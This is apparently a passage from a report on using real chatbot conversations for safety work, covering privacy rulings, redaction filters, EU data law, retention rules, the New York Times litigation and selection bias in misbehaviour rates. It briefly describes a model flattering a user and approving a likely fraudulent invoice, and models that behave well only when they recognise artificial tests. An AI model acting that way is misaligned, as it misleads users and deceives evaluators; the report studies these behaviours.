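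| Quebec | Account-free web users got too little information, and the default broke section 9.1 | Recommends training off by default | Unresolved on consent and retention, conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability |

The federal office changed its position for later models because OpenAI had a better filter and had promised more openness, and because the public had become more familiar with AI. It reasoned that users are now more likely to understand the basics of model training and may therefore expect it. It inferred this from the growth in use, which is indirect evidence because people can use a product every day without learning what happens to their messages.

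OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had complied with the laws in most respects. It still agreed to publish and promote a Canadian blog post about its privacy practices, to start showing visitors without an account the training notice before their first message within three months, and to report on its progress every quarter. The offices had asked for a permanent, conspicuous notice inside ChatGPT, and a blog post is a weak substitute for a warning that people see as they type. The federal office, which cannot order OpenAI to follow its recommendations, accepted that the commitments met their intent.

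Quebec's recommendation would change the supply of real transcripts the most. Few people opted out when training was on by default, so there is little reason to expect many to opt in if it were off. Developers would have clearer permission to use each conversation, but the conversations would come from a smaller and probably less typical group of users.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, in which Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. Among other things, they train it not to describe itself as if it were human and to be less inclined to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. They don't see usernames,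 and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before the prompts reach them, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. This is one person's impression, but it doesn't fit well with what the federal office had said four months earlier about what users now expect. A user may know that ChatGPT learns from chats without expecting a stranger to read them.

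Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human readers. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on personalised AI may access some of it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that in Europe, the company that collects the data has the duty to tell users.

### What a contractor can and cannot label

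Suppose the bookkeeper pastes in the supplier's message and ChatGPT replies, "Good thinking to check! Everything looks in order, and here is a friendly confirmation." The log contains the time, the product and the model version. It might also contain a thumbs-up, because the bookkeeper got the quick answer they wanted.

A contractor reading the same exchange can add judgments that aren't in the log. They can mark that the reply flatters the user and misses a common sign of fraud, judge how serious each fault is, and rank a more careful reply above this one. They may also notice a problem that isn't on any list yet, such as a confirmation email that implies that the firm has already checked the new account.

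A grader model can make many of the same judgements far more cheaply, but someone first has to define flattery, and human ratings can be used to check whether the grader applies that definition sensibly. Those ratings depend on the company's instructions. If the instructions count every compliment as flattery, even careful contractors will mark deserved praise as a fault.

The contractor cannot tell whether a bookkeeper or a developer running a test typed the message. They also cannot tell whether the supplier did change banks, whether the firm paid, or whether the user ignored the advice and made a phone call. Sycophancy is hard to judge for the same reason. If ChatGPT calls a business plan excellent, a reader who knows nothing about the business can object to the tone but may not be able to tell whether the praise is wrong.

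Human review therefore improves behaviour labels but adds little to the provenance label, especially once software has removed personal details from the chat.

### How Privacy Filter masks a message

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal information in text so that other software can remove it. It is probably a relative of the filter that reassured the federal office. The joint report doesn't name that tool, but OpenAI gave the regulators results on one of the benchmarks it uses for Privacy Filter, and OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter internally. The model card, a technical description by OpenAI (2026), explains how the released version works:

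1. Software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model scores every token using the text on both sides of it. It has eight categories of private information: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A token can be the beginning, middle or end of a private passage, or a whole passage by itself. With one extra class for ordinary text, that makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible labels.
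3. A decoder chooses the best sequence of labels for the whole text, allowing only sequences that make sense. A name can't have a middle without a beginning, for example. Users can adjust the decoder to mask more or less.
4. Other software replaces each private passage, usually with the name of its category in brackets.

Suppose the supplier writes, "This is Dana Whitlock at Whitlock Timber. Our new account number is 30417725." After masking, the message would probably read, "This is (private person) at Whitlock Timber. Our new account number is (account number)." None of the eight categories covers companies, so the company's name would probably stay, and here it reveals the surname.

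OpenAI measures accuracy by recall, the share of private tokens that the filter catches, and precision, the share of masked tokens that are private. On PII-Masking-300k, a large benchmark of invented text, recall is 98.0% and precision is 94.0%. Precision rose to 96.8% after OpenAI corrected for private information that the filter caught but the benchmark's labels missed. OpenAI didn't correct for text that was labeled private but that the filter left unmasked, because its automated reviewer matched human judgments on those cases only 85% of the time.

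Recall of 98% per token is less protective than it sounds. If a chat contains 20 private tokens and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Misses tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably lower, but a company that processes a million such chats will still let many private details through.

### What the filter misses

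The benchmark results also depend on helpful context. OpenAI made about 1,200 short English examples of each of three kinds: those with a clue, such as "my home landline number", before the private detail, those with a clue after it, and those with no clue. The table gives the recall for each kind.

| Type of information | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
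| Account numbers | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Secrets | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

These are invented stress tests, so the percentages don't translate directly to ChatGPT traffic. Still, people often paste a bare phone number or address that they explained several messages earlier or not at all. In another test, the text introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later. The further apart the two were, the more often the filter missed the number.

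The filter also protects some people less well than others. According to the model card, it may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials. In OpenAI's tests with invented text in 13 further languages, recall ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. Recall was 79.5% on a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, but rose to 96% after further training on a tenth of that set's training examples. This suggests that OpenAI's internal version could do much better on chats than the public one.

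Some private information lies outside the eight categories. "I've been off work with depression since my husband left" contains no name, number or address, so the filter has nothing to mask. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that removing the identifiers around such a statement breaks its link to a person. That is often true, but a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job together can identify someone. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization tool".

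### What masking does to the transcript

Masking can also remove too much. OpenAI demonstrates the filter on a work email about a product launch, and the masked version hides the launch date and the number of a project file. Neither obviously identifies a private person. With those details hidden, a contractor could not judge whether ChatGPT gave good advice about the schedule. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a US judge told OpenAI to redo its redaction of 20 million chats and remove less.

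Masking would be particularly harmful for the invoice request. If the user pastes in the old and new bank details, the filter may replace both account numbers with the same placeholder, hiding the change that was the warning sign. A grader might then mark a good reply as wrong because it refers to a difference the grader can't see. The behaviour label would be wrong, even though the provenance label would still be right.

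Placeholders are also easy to spot, since real users don't type "private person" in brackets. If a researcher trains a detector on masked deployment transcripts and unmasked benchmark items, the detector can learn that placeholders mean deployment. Its AUROC could then be close to 1 even if it had learned nothing else about real use. The researcher can avoid this by masking both groups the same way, although real chats would still contain more placeholders if they contain more personal details.

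Placeholders in a replayed conversation might indicate to a model that someone has processed the text and that no user is waiting. No published study seems to have tested this. The replay study is slightly reassuring because GPT-5.2 misclassified few of the de-identified ChatGPT transcripts as evaluations, but newer models may be better at detecting such clues.

Developers can replace personal details with invented ones instead. "Dana Whitlock" becomes "Karen Mills", and the account number becomes another number of the same length. The message looks natural again and the two bank accounts stay different. But the software has to use the same substitute throughout a long chat and preserve every relationship that matters to the answer, such as whether a birth date makes someone old enough for a pension. The transcript is also a little less authentic, since the software invented some of its facts.

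### Letting only models read the chats

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, automates most of this process. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and description. Clio drops groups that are too small, because a description of a few unusual chats might identify someone, and the model also checks for any remaining private information. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

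To test Clio, the team made about 20,000 artificial chats with known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It can also reveal patterns that a contractor reading one chat at a time would miss. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, though each prompt might have looked harmless by itself.

This addresses the Canadian offices' concern about human trainers better than redaction does, because analysts don't need to see users' words. Consent is still an issue, because a model processes the sensitive content and Quebec's office holds that the default-privacy rule covers using information as well as disclosing it.

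Clio's summaries are also a poor substitute for transcripts in safety work. An analyst who doubts a label can't check it by reading the group's description. With only a summary, developers can't replay the conversation to a new model or train on it. The minimum group size, which protects people with unusual problems, also hides failures that have happened only a few times.

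## European law on training with user conversations

In the European Union, a company can sometimes train a model on people's chats without their consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and consent is only one option. Another is legitimate interest, for which a company must show that it has a good reason, that it needs the data, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that reason. The GDPR doesn't rank one basis above another, whereas the Canadian findings on ChatGPT depended largely on consent.

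In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how the legitimate-interest test applies to AI models. The EDPB, in which Europe's national regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, replied that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion guides those regulators and doesn't approve or forbid any particular company's practice.

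If the provider of a chat product wants to keep 100,000 real chats and use them to train a model to behave safely with real users, the proposal has to pass all three steps of the test.

### A precise and present interest

The interest must be lawful, clearly worded, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives three examples that may qualify: developing a conversational agent to assist users, building an AI system to detect fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. Safety training is similar enough to these examples that the proposal would probably meet this requirement.

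The provider's stated aim could still fail if it is worded too broadly, as "making AI safe" would be. "Reducing how often the model confirms payments to changed bank accounts" is specific, and the provider can show that the problem exists by measuring it in its own traffic. A risk that might appear only in a future model would be harder to present as real.

### Whether synthetic data would do

At the necessity step, a regulator asks whether the chats would serve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method exists. The obvious alternative is synthetic data, meaning conversations invented by people or models. The EDPB raises this alternative when discussing the use of personal data to avoid bias and errors. Personal data is necessary for that purpose only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't achieve it effectively.

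Whether training on real chats can be justified depends heavily on how good the substitute has to be. The EDPB refers to alternatives that work "just as effectively", but in a footnote it also quotes a 2008 opinion by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who argued that an alternative only has to "perform adequately". Under the first standard, a modest benefit from using real chats might be enough to justify them. The second could rule them out if synthetic chats were available, even if those worked slightly worse.

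Synthetic data would probably be enough for invoice fraud. A developer can write thousands of invoices with changed bank details, and the model can learn the same thing from them as from real data. The case for real chats is stronger when developers want safe behaviour to carry over from training to real use, because a model that recognises its training examples as artificial might learn to behave well only when it sees similar ones. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.2 could easily distinguish traditional tests from real traffic, but the study didn't include the best synthetic chats, so it is only weak evidence that real ones are needed.

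The provider could test how many real chats it needs by training three copies of the model: one on synthetic chats, one on a mixture that includes 10,000 real chats, and one on all 100,000 real chats. It could then compare how often each copy misbehaves on fresh traffic. If the second copy did as well as the third, the other 90,000 chats would be unnecessary. The EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of data, so the provider should expect to be asked why it needs 100,000 chats.

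Developers can more easily show that user conversations are necessary for measuring a model's behavior than for training it. They can't use invented chats to estimate how often a model misbehaves with real users, because nobody knows whether the mix of requests matches real use.

### The balance against users' rights

The third step is to weigh the provider's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the chats, including privacy, control over their own information, and protection from financial harm. The EDPB asks regulators to consider how many people the processing affects, whether any are children, and how private the information is. It says that using financial or location data can have a serious impact, and the account numbers in the bookkeeper's invoice are financial data.

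Users' reasonable expectations also matter, and mentioning training in the privacy policy doesn't prove that users expect it. Regulators may also consider whether the processing only tailors the service to the user who supplied the data or changes it for everyone, as training a general model does.

A provider that seems likely to fail this step can add safeguards, but they count only if they go beyond its existing legal duties. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, waiting between collecting and using the data so that people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. Training on the 100,000 chats would have a reasonable chance of passing with measures like these, but probably not if the provider offered only a sentence in its privacy policy.

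### Safety work and product improvement

No European regulator seems to treat safety training as a separate category. The EDPB applies the same three steps to it as to any other development work, so a developer who wants it treated differently has to argue for that when weighing the interests.

That argument has some basis. In a 2023 case about Meta, which the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could in principle be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing, its effect on users, and the fact that they couldn't reasonably expect it. Preventing fraud or self-harm is a more important aim than making a product more pleasant, and the EDPB lets regulators count benefits to the people whose data a company uses.

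Much of the work serves both safety and commercial aims. For example, a model that invents fewer facts is safer and also sells better. A regulator would therefore have good reason to look at what the provider does with the chats and give little weight to the project's name.

Legislators have made at least one explicit exception for related work. The EDPB points to rules in the EU's AI Act for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. These rules don't cover safety training in general.

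### Purpose limitation and the right to object

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must specify why it is collecting personal data and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose. If a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant about an invoice and the provider also wants to train on the request, the provider should explain that at the outset. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects some detail, such as the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether the company is developing it for research or for sale.

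Different stages of developing a model can also count as separate processing activities. A justification for replaying chats to measure a model therefore wouldn't automatically cover training on them, and the provider couldn't simply pass chats it collected for safety work to an advertising team. It would be sensible to record each chat's permitted purposes next to its provenance label.

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 of the GDPR also gives people a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it shows compelling reasons that override theirs. An unconditional opt-out is stronger because the user needn't give a reason.

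An objection is much easier to honour before training than after. Deleting a chat from the training set doesn't remove its influence on a finished model, which may have memorised parts of the chat. The EDPB considers such a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, whether through an attack or ordinary questions.

If a model was trained unlawfully and still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the provider may lawfully keep using it, and any other company should check where the model came from before deploying it. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB says the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. Developers therefore have a legal as well as an ethical reason to test for memorised chats.

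### Health details and people who never used the product

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A company that relies on legitimate interest to process such data also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent.

This is probably the proposal's most serious legal problem. If 2% of the 100,000 chats mention someone's health, the three-step test alone can't justify using those 2,000 chats. Masking names and numbers leaves the health details in place. The provider could try to remove every such chat, but its model would then learn nothing from the conversations in which bad advice might do the most harm.

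Chats also contain information about other people. The EDPB distinguishes first-party data, which comes from people who have a direct relationship with the company, from third-party data. The supplier's name and bank details are third-party data, even though the provider received them through its own product. The supplier has no account setting to change and probably doesn't know there is anything to object to.

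The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else. It makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB, discussing data scraped from the web, insists on applying the exception strictly. Contacting every supplier, colleague and relative mentioned in 100,000 chats would be impractical, and finding their addresses would mean collecting still more data about them. The provider can probably help these people most by masking their details.

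### When de-identified chats are still personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a provider might try to avoid these duties by removing the links between conversations and accounts. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*), and gave some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had failed in its duty to inform the commenters. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, but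 the Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside, according to its press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025).

According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the comments related to their writers because they expressed the writers' personal opinions. But coded data may be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has, and is reasonably likely to use, a means of identifying the person. The table applies this reasoning to chats.

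| Who holds the de-identified chats | Can they identify the user? | Personal data in their hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider that keeps the account links | Yes, from its own records | Yes |
| Outside researcher with short, generic requests | Probably not | Probably not |
| Outside researcher with long chats that mention a firm, a town and a job | Often, with a web search | Probably yes |
| Anyone who downloads a public release | Some of them probably can | Yes, for those who can |

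Even after masking, a chat can reveal much more than a comment about a bank. Constantin reports that OpenAI's contractors can also see a summary of the user's "memories" above a prompt. The summary sometimes shows how the person has used ChatGPT and where they may live. Such details make it harder to argue that the contractors can't identify anyone.

Under the judgment, the GDPR may not apply to the work of outside researchers who can't identify anyone in the transcripts. The provider that hands them over remains bound by the GDPR, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) emphasises. The Court judges the duty to inform from the provider's point of view at the time of collection, so the provider should tell users then that outside researchers may receive their chats. A provider that left this out of its notice can't fix the omission by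 later replacing names with codes.

Letting researchers run their analyses on the provider's computers, without taking copies away, would reduce the risk to users but leave the provider in control of what outsiders can check. Removing the most identifiable chats before sharing is simpler but makes the sample less representative.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One of its two main parts amends the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved this part in June, and it took effect in July. The other part would amend the GDPR and is not yet law.

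The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms that the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on the GDPR part on 21 October. Parliament still has to agree its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects this in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate a final text with the Commission only after that. For now, the existing GDPR applies.

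The governments changed their minds during the year about the Commission's proposed clause on legitimate interest for AI. They opposed it in April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, and a draft from 21 May still left it out, but the October text restores it as Article 88bis. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the clause would state expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, while keeping the balancing test and the Article 21 right to object.

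Supporters want legal certainty. The German law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, welcomes the Commission's version in principle because it would reduce reliance on consent, which the firm considers barely workable. Irish minister Thomas Byrne, quoted in White's (2026) *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, argues that the wider package will cut compliance costs and help innovation.

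The privacy group noyb calls the clause "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers, and that the clause's safeguards merely repeat existing duties. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, advised in February that the clause was unnecessary, and asked for a clearer test and more transparency if lawmakers kept it.

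If Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives, noyb's claim about automatic approval is overstated. The EDPB already accepts that AI development can be a legitimate interest, so the clause would mostly put an existing interpretation into law. noyb's point about the safeguards is stronger. The Commission's original proposal included an unconditional right to object (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals*, 2025), and the Council's reference to Article 21 seems weaker.

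For the 100,000 chats, the larger change would be a new exception for special-category data. Cornelißen explains that health details and similar information could remain in training data if they were there incidentally, but a company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would help a provider whose general collection happened to include a few medical details, but not one that deliberately collected chats from people in a mental health crisis to teach a model to respond better.

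## How long conversations are kept and who agrees to share them

Even with a sound legal basis, a provider can use only the chats it still has. How long it keeps them depends on its policy, the user's settings, the account's contract and sometimes a court order. The user's settings often also determine whether the provider may train on their chats, so the archive is smaller than the full traffic and not representative of it.

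### Anthropic's 2025 choice

Until 2025, Anthropic stood out among AI companies for not training on consumers' chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) changed this for Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions from those accounts. New users choose whether to allow training when they sign up. Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up and had to make it by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. The deadline was originally 28 September, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2025).

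If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years. If not, the earlier 30-day limit still applies. The new terms cover only new chats and old ones the user resumes, and Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat for future training. Users can change the setting at any time.

The same setting covers Anthropic's use of chats to improve its models' skills, such as coding, and to strengthen its safeguards against scams and abuse. A bookkeeper who is willing to share a suspicious invoice to improve fraud detection, but not to improve the product, can't agree to only the first use.

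Anthropic has better evidence of a choice from existing users, who had to select an answer in a pop-up, than OpenAI had from the Canadians who never changed a setting. How much better depends on which answer was preselected. heise online's *Opt-out required* describes the change as one that users have to opt out of, which suggests that people who clicked through without reading gave permission.

The gap between five-year and 30-day retention also makes users who allow training overrepresented in an archive. Suppose 60% of users allow it and everyone chats equally often. After five years, the provider holds 60 months of chats from those users and one month from the rest. About 99% of the archive then comes from users who allow training, though they produce only 60% of the traffic.

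### Defaults by product

These arrangements mostly exclude business customers. Anthropic's change doesn't apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or its API, even when customers use the API through Amazon or Google. OpenAI's rules come from *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which Brad Lightcap wrote as the company's chief operating officer. The table shows both companies' rules as they described them in 2025.

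| Product | How long the company keeps a conversation | Training by default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Each user decides; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | The customer's administrator decides; deleted chats go within 30 days | No |
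| OpenAI API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; some features store content for longer | No |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs it | No |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max, training allowed | Five years | Yes, by the user's selection |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max, training refused | 30 days | No |
| Claude for business, and API | Separate commercial terms | Separate commercial terms |

OpenAI keeps data past its deletion periods when it has to for legal or security reasons. Temporary Chats in personal accounts probably last about 30 days too. According to a filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers suing OpenAI, the company told a US court in May 2026 that it keeps material that long even when it is marked for deletion.

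Zero data retention causes the largest gap in the conversations available for labeling. If a payment system sends each day's invoices to OpenAI under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI has no transcript to label, and only the customer could supply one.

### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Old chats are evidence of what ChatGPT reproduced, and in January 2025 the newspaper and other publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting some of these chats.

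Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes about evidence in the case, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Four months later she still had no clear answer, and on 13 May she directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *Order*). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

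The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as the API. It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or customers with zero data retention, whose conversations weren't stored. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve chats, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI could return to normal deletion from 26 September 2025. It had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to a long list of websites, most with names that resemble those of news outlets.

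### The fight over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to examine chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, separate from those it held under the preservation order. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million chats as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with no business or API traffic. The law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample leaves out temporary and deleted chats.

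OpenAI and the publishers next disagreed over who should search the sample. OpenAI wanted to look for chats related to the publishers' articles and hand over only those. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The publishers insisted on the whole sample. OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but a search for known phrases can miss a close paraphrase, and outsiders couldn't have checked what the search missed.

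Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations on 7 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that on 2 December she refused to reconsider, because OpenAI hadn't shown that users' privacy was at risk once it had de-identified the conversations and a protective order limited their use. Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026. By then OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. Wang soon made OpenAI redo it, and OpenAI delivered the replacement on 22 January.

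In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after de-identifying them, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The publishers say that the larger set already existed in de-identified form while OpenAI was telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million chats. OpenAI replies that both sets come from the same body of conversations as the sample and are not a new source of data.

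In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the preservation order and had to replace over a million of the chats they had selected (about 5%) because the originals were gone. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched pages from the web. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the motion's claims "blatantly false allegations". In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

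### Why OpenAI can't train on chats held for a court

The preservation order only required OpenAI to keep chats. It covered more than four months of chats that OpenAI would otherwise have lost, including the sensitive ones that people tend to delete, but it didn't give OpenAI any permission that the users had withheld.

Lightcap writes that OpenAI stores the held chats in a separate system, that only a small legal and security team can open them, and that OpenAI can use them only to meet its legal obligations. The order also did not change users' training settings. In Europe, purpose limitation would be a further obstacle to training on the chats, since a company that keeps data to satisfy a court has not collected it to train a model.

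The 20 million chats are slightly different because OpenAI copied them from its ordinary logs. The lawsuit doesn't change whether a user has allowed training on the original chats. The publishers' lawyers and consultants may examine the copies only for the case, so they can't pass them to safety researchers.

### The rate that nobody observes

A provider that studies only the chats it has permission to use will measure the wrong rate if the other users' chats differ. Let c be the share of users who permit use, r1 the rate of misbehaviour in their chats and r0 the rate in everyone else's. If all users send the same number of messages, the true rate is

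r = c·r1 + (1 − c)·r0

Suppose 60% of users let the provider use their chats, and the model gives 20 bad replies per 100,000 in those chats and 60 per 100,000 in the others. The true rate is then r = 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 per 100,000. The provider observes 20, so the true rate is 1.8 times the rate it reports.

A larger sample doesn't help. With 700,000 replies from users who permit use of their conversations, the provider would find about 140 bad ones and calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 23 per 100,000. The estimate would look precise, but the true rate would be far outside that interval.

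Some users send more messages than others, so c should be the share of messages that come from users who permit use. If the 60% of users who give permission send only half the messages, the true rate in this example rises to 40.

Comparisons between models are less distorted. Suppose a new model halves both rates, to 10 and 30. The true rate falls from 36 to 18 and the observed rate from 20 to 10, so the provider correctly reports that misbehaviour has halved. The comparison becomes inaccurate if the new model improves mainly on the subjects that permitting users bring up, or if the mix of permitting users changes between the two measurements, as it might after a pop-up like Anthropic's.

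The error could also be in the opposite direction. People may withhold chats about illness or debt, where a model's mistakes might be more common. But a company lawyer who routinely turns training off may ask only ordinary questions about contracts.

The same problem came up in the New York case, this time with chats that users had deleted rather than refused to share. OpenAI argued that it was keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little. In *Order*, a second decision issued three days after the first, Wang (2025) pointed out that this argument assumes deleted chats are like the ones that were kept. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Stein later called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for such reasons,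 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That inference was enough to justify keeping the data, but it doesn't show how many such users exist.

Wang asked the parties to propose a way to find out whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the rest. OpenAI later searched some of its logs in a court-ordered sampling exercise, but the results are redacted in the public version of the publishers' filing.

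### What could put limits on r0

Arithmetic alone gives almost no information about the true rate. The unobserved rate, r0, could be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000, which in the example puts the true rate between 12 and 40,012. If the provider assumes that r0 is between a fifth of r1 and five times r1, the range narrows to between about 14 and 52. This narrower range depends entirely on the assumption, so the provider should state the assumption next to the result.

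Measuring r0 directly would be better. During the 30 days before deletion, an automated grader could check a random sample of chats from users who refused to share them and save only the total flagged. If it flagged 30 of 50,000 replies, the estimate of r0 would be 60 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 86, and the true overall rate would probably lie between 28 and 46. No person would read the chats and no model would train on them, but the provider would still need a legal basis and a clear notice. Someone who turned off "model improvement" might reasonably feel that this went against the intent of the setting.

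A provider could instead ask a random sample of users who refused to share their chats for permission to study one week of them, for measurement only. Those who agree would still differ from those who don't, but they would probably resemble the refusers more than the original volunteers do. If their rate were 55 and the volunteers' rate were 20, the provider's published figure would probably be too low.

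Reweighting is easier but less effective. If the chats users refuse to share are longer on average, the provider can give more weight to the long chats that users agreed to share. This corrects for length and any other feature the provider records for both groups, but not for users' reasons for refusing.

### What deletion does to old labels

Behaviour labels go out of date when a developer finds a bug in its grader or discovers a new kind of misbehaviour. The developer then has to run a new grader over the old transcripts, which it can't do for the ones it has deleted. If it keeps logs for 30 days and first hears of a behaviour in December, it can't check whether the model was already doing it in June. Anthropic says it keeps chats for five years to better support model development and safety, and being able to relabel old transcripts is probably part of the reason.

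Partial deletion is more misleading than complete deletion, because an auditor can still calculate a rate from the remaining data. Suppose a provider grades 100,000 replies in January and flags 36. By December, users have deleted the chats behind 10,000 of those replies, including 18 of the flagged ones, perhaps because people dislike keeping conversations that went badly. An auditor who runs the same grader on the remaining replies finds 18 in 90,000, or 20 per 100,000. The rate seems to have fallen by almost half, though the model's replies haven't changed. The auditor may wrongly conclude that the provider exaggerated in January.

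Developers can reduce this problem by grading every chat at the same age, such as a week after it ends, and by keeping the totals, the grader's version and a count of later deletions. An auditor could then see how much of the original sample was missing, but nobody could check the label on a deleted chat.

Storage can have a similar effect. OpenAI said in a court filing that it compresses older conversations and moves them offline, where it can search only a few details such as the date. To find every chat that mentions a changed bank account, it would have to decompress billions of them. The publishers dispute how hard such searches are, but a developer that wants to relabel old data would be wise to set aside a searchable sample while the chats are new.

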